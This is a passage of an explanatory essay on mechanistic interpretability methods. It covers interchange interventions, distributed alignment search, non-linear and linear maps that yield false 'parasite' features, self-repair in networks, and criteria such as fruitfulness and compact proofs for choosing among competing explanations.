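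According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), this means that changing the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then changing the algorithm. In the strictest version, each variable has its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. The hypothesis is that the model adds as children do at school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one.

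1. The researcher runs the network on 27 + 64, and it returns 91.
2. She runs it on 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and records the part of the internal state that supposedly holds the carry.
3. She runs 27 + 64 again, but overwrites that part with the recorded values.
4. She works out what the algorithm would return if the carry in 27 + 64 were 0. The tens digit would be 8 instead of 9, so the network should now return 81.

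Setting the carry to 0 could correspond to many different changes inside the network, just as "one debt" could mean a mortgage or a credit card balance. Copying the internal values from a real run in which the carry is 0 determines which change to make.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of research, defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. But a part that does nothing can score well. When both sums need a carry, or neither does, the algorithm predicts no change, and overwriting an idle neuron changes nothing, so the outputs match. If half the pairs are like this, the idle neuron scores 0.50.

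The test also checks less than the definition requires, because it covers only internal states that the network reaches on actual inputs (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026). According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so the researcher has to choose them, as Bob has to choose a neighbourhood.

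### Features spread over several neurons

A network can spread the carry across more than one neuron. Suppose two neurons have activations u and v, and the network carries a one whenever u + v is positive. In one run (u, v) is (3, 2), and in another it is (−1, −1). Copying only u from the second run into the first gives (−1, 2), and copying only v gives (3, −1). Both sums are still positive, so someone who tested the neurons separately would conclude that neither matters.

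The solution is to describe the state by the sum u + v and the difference u − v, then copy only the sum. The sum becomes −2 and the difference stays at 1, so u = −0.5 and v = −1.5, and the carry disappears. The sum of u and v therefore caused the carry, and the claim that neuron u caused it is hard to defend.

Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, and nobody knows in advance which combination to use. *Distributed alignment search* learns one. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the choice of directions until interchange interventions produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. The search optimises the same quantity that is later used as evidence.

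### How many explanations pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether only one explanation can pass such tests. The researchers used networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is deleted, and then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Separately, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention.

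| What they searched for | Requirement | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors | 85 |
| Readings of the circuits as logic gates | Every gate consistent with its neuron's activity | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Locations for the two algorithms | Interchange accuracy of 1 | 159 |

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the 45,702 explanations in the last two rows are incompatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed.

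Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

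Some of this variety is harmless. If two neurons carry the same information, explanations that place a variable in one or the other may both be partly right. XOR also has only four inputs apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The disagreement about algorithms is more serious. The network might run both algorithms in different neurons, but a perfect score for one would not justify saying the network uses it rather than the other.

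Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, and so needn't be unique. Every reading of a perfect circuit gives the same outputs, so any of them is enough for Alice if her questions are about inputs, but not for the auditor, who wants to know whether one of the steps represents race.

### Maps that can do the computation themselves

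The sum of u and v is a *linear* feature, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
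- No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem uses interventions that copy from other runs, like the ones above. Its proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a network adds 27 and 64 without any carry, but the researcher claims that it has one and copies the supposed carry from 18 + 11. Since every internal state identifies its input, the map can encode the whole input in each of the new variables. After the swap, the supposed carry encodes 18 + 11, and the other variables encode 27 + 64. The map can then calculate that the algorithm's output should be 81 and translate the mixed variables into a state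 from which the network returns 81, such as one close to its state for 40 + 41.

The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, a random network scored over 80%.

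These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A test that untrained networks pass is not severe in Mayo's sense, because it probably wouldn't have exposed a false claim about the trained network. However, accuracy stayed at only about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, which the researchers attribute to a map that was still not powerful enough.

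### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which worked fairly well in the experiment with names. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, whereas the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to balance a map's power against its accuracy.

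*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can produce false explanations. Suppose a language model's internal state includes two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, and it has no effect on the verb. The second, b, makes the next verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" give b a value of −1.

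We can also describe the state by p = a and q = b − 2a, which is a reversible linear map. For the man's sentence, q = −1 + 2 = 1. If we keep q and copy p = 1 from the woman's sentence, b becomes q + 2p = 3, and the verb changes to "are". The model appears to use the subject's gender to decide between singular and plural only because of this map.

Sutter and colleagues found a map with this effect in a real language model, Pythia-1B. They also found a suspicious carry in Llama. Earlier work had failed to locate the carry using rotations, the most common kind of linear map. A slightly more flexible map could control the tens digit, but removing the two dimensions it used only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The small drop might mean that the map's dimensions play some minor role, but a model that depended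 on them for carrying should have got many more sums wrong.

They also linked the same signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which is hard to explain if the signal is a carry. Llama may still store a carry non-linearly. Anyone who only wants to change the model's answers could still use the signal.

Restricting the map further would help, but not completely. The paper proves that rotations can also create false features, under stricter conditions.

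### Testing on new inputs and untrained networks

Another reply is that if a map carries out the algorithm itself, it must have memorised its training cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on sentences with names absent from its training, though the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way, just as the horse classifier's test pictures had to include some without the watermark.

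Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network. If the carry scored 0.95 in Llama and 0.93 in a copy with random parameters, the 0.95 would be almost no evidence for the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper argues for testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

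A high average can also hide the cases where an explanation fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking for groups of inputs within which the swaps work, then training a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to them. Suppose an explanation is right for 90% of inputs, and swaps fail whenever either input comes from the other 10%. The accuracy over random pairs is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An explanation that fails occasionally on every kind of input could get the same score, but the groups would show the difference. Alice could then use the classifier to find out whether the explanation applies to her.

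Interventions can mislead by pushing a network's internal states outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, do this even when the outputs are as predicted. The network's behaviour in such states may be weak evidence of how it normally works, just as a model's scores for impossible applicants may be weak evidence of how it scores real ones.

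Interchange accuracy is a proportion, so Bob's 300-query test can certify it too, as long as the researcher fixed the map beforehand. The test then uses pairs of inputs instead of single inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes an "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose guarantee holds no matter when the tester decides to stop. Such certificates limit sampling error, but a false carry could also receive one.

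### Parts that compensate for one another

One simple test of whether a network needs a part is to delete the part and measure how far accuracy falls. Sutter and colleagues caution that a small fall does not prove the part was unused, because language models can compensate for deleted parts. They cite a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who called this self-repair the "hydra effect".

Suppose part A normally adds 0.30 to a score, and part B adds nothing. If a researcher deletes A, B becomes active and adds 0.25, so the score falls by only 0.05. If she deletes A and also holds B at its normal value, the score falls by 0.30. An engineer can use the 0.05 figure to predict what will happen if he removes A, while Alice can use the 0.30 figure to see how much A contributed to the actual prediction.

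If the prediction changes only when the score falls by more than 0.10, it would have been the same without A, even though A produced it. The claim that A caused the prediction is then true if we hold B fixed, but false if we let B respond. A certificate for such a claim has to state whether the other parts are held fixed or allowed to respond.

Compensation differs from the case of the applicant with four problems, where both pairs were present from the start. B does nothing until someone removes A, so a record of the normal run would not show that B is a backup, and the researcher has to delete A and see what else changes. Testing every pair of parts takes far more work than testing each part alone, since a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. A third part could also be a backup for both members of a pair.

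### Choosing among explanations that pass

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a way to choose among competing explanations of a network's internals. They were partly responding to a case in which two research teams had given inconsistent explanations of the same model, both apparently valid. In their framework, an explanation must first meet four conditions. It must be about the network itself, not the sampling method or other properties of the wider system. It must also refer to real things inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then compare explanations by their *virtues*, properties that they take to be signs of truth. These include:

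- *Accuracy*, the probability of the data already collected if the explanation E is true, or P(old data | E).
- *Fruitfulness*, the same for data not available when someone devised the explanation, or P(new data | E).
- *Co-explanation*, how much better E accounts for observations together than separately, or log[P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].
- *Simplicity*, measured by the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
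- *Being hard to vary*, which means that no small edit would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.
- *Lawfulness*, or appealing to general principles about neural networks.

Most of these would not help much with the XOR network. All of its explanations fit the data perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them. The log of a perfect accuracy is 0, so whether an explanation is hard to vary depends only on whether a small edit could shorten it without a greater loss of accuracy. Many explanations could pass that test, each shorter than its near neighbours. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of an entirely different one.

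Simplicity is more effective against unrestricted maps if we count the map as part of the explanation. The carry algorithm is short, but a map that handles every pair of sums separately could be enormous. Watson and Floridi's complexity score would not include the map's size, because Alice could predict the algorithm's outputs without seeing the map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for this field is still an open question, so their framework does not specify how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

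Simplicity probably doesn't indicate truth here either. The carry algorithm seems simple to people who learned it at school, but training rewards a network for right answers whether or not its method seems natural to us. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to do addition.

Fruitfulness is a better guide, because it requires predictions that the search did not optimise. If two dimensions in Llama held the carry, removing them should have caused errors in most sums that need a carry, but it didn't. The map that failed on unfamiliar names was also unfruitful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy but poorly for fruitfulness and lawfulness.

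Ayonrinde and Jaburi find *compact proofs* the most promising method. A compact proof uses an explanation to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input would also prove a limit, but for two-digit sums that takes 8,100 runs. If a network handles the two columns separately and passes only a carry between them, a proof could check just 262 cases, made up of 100 pairs of ones digits and 81 pairs of tens digits checked both with and without a carry. If the columns interacted in some other way, those cases would not cover the network's behaviour, and the proof would fail or give a weaker limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Gross and colleagues, who found that more faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and tighter limits.

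Such a proof tests whether an explanation describes real structure in the network, and a flexible map cannot pass the test by doing the computation itself. Two different explanations could still lead to equally good proofs, and nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.
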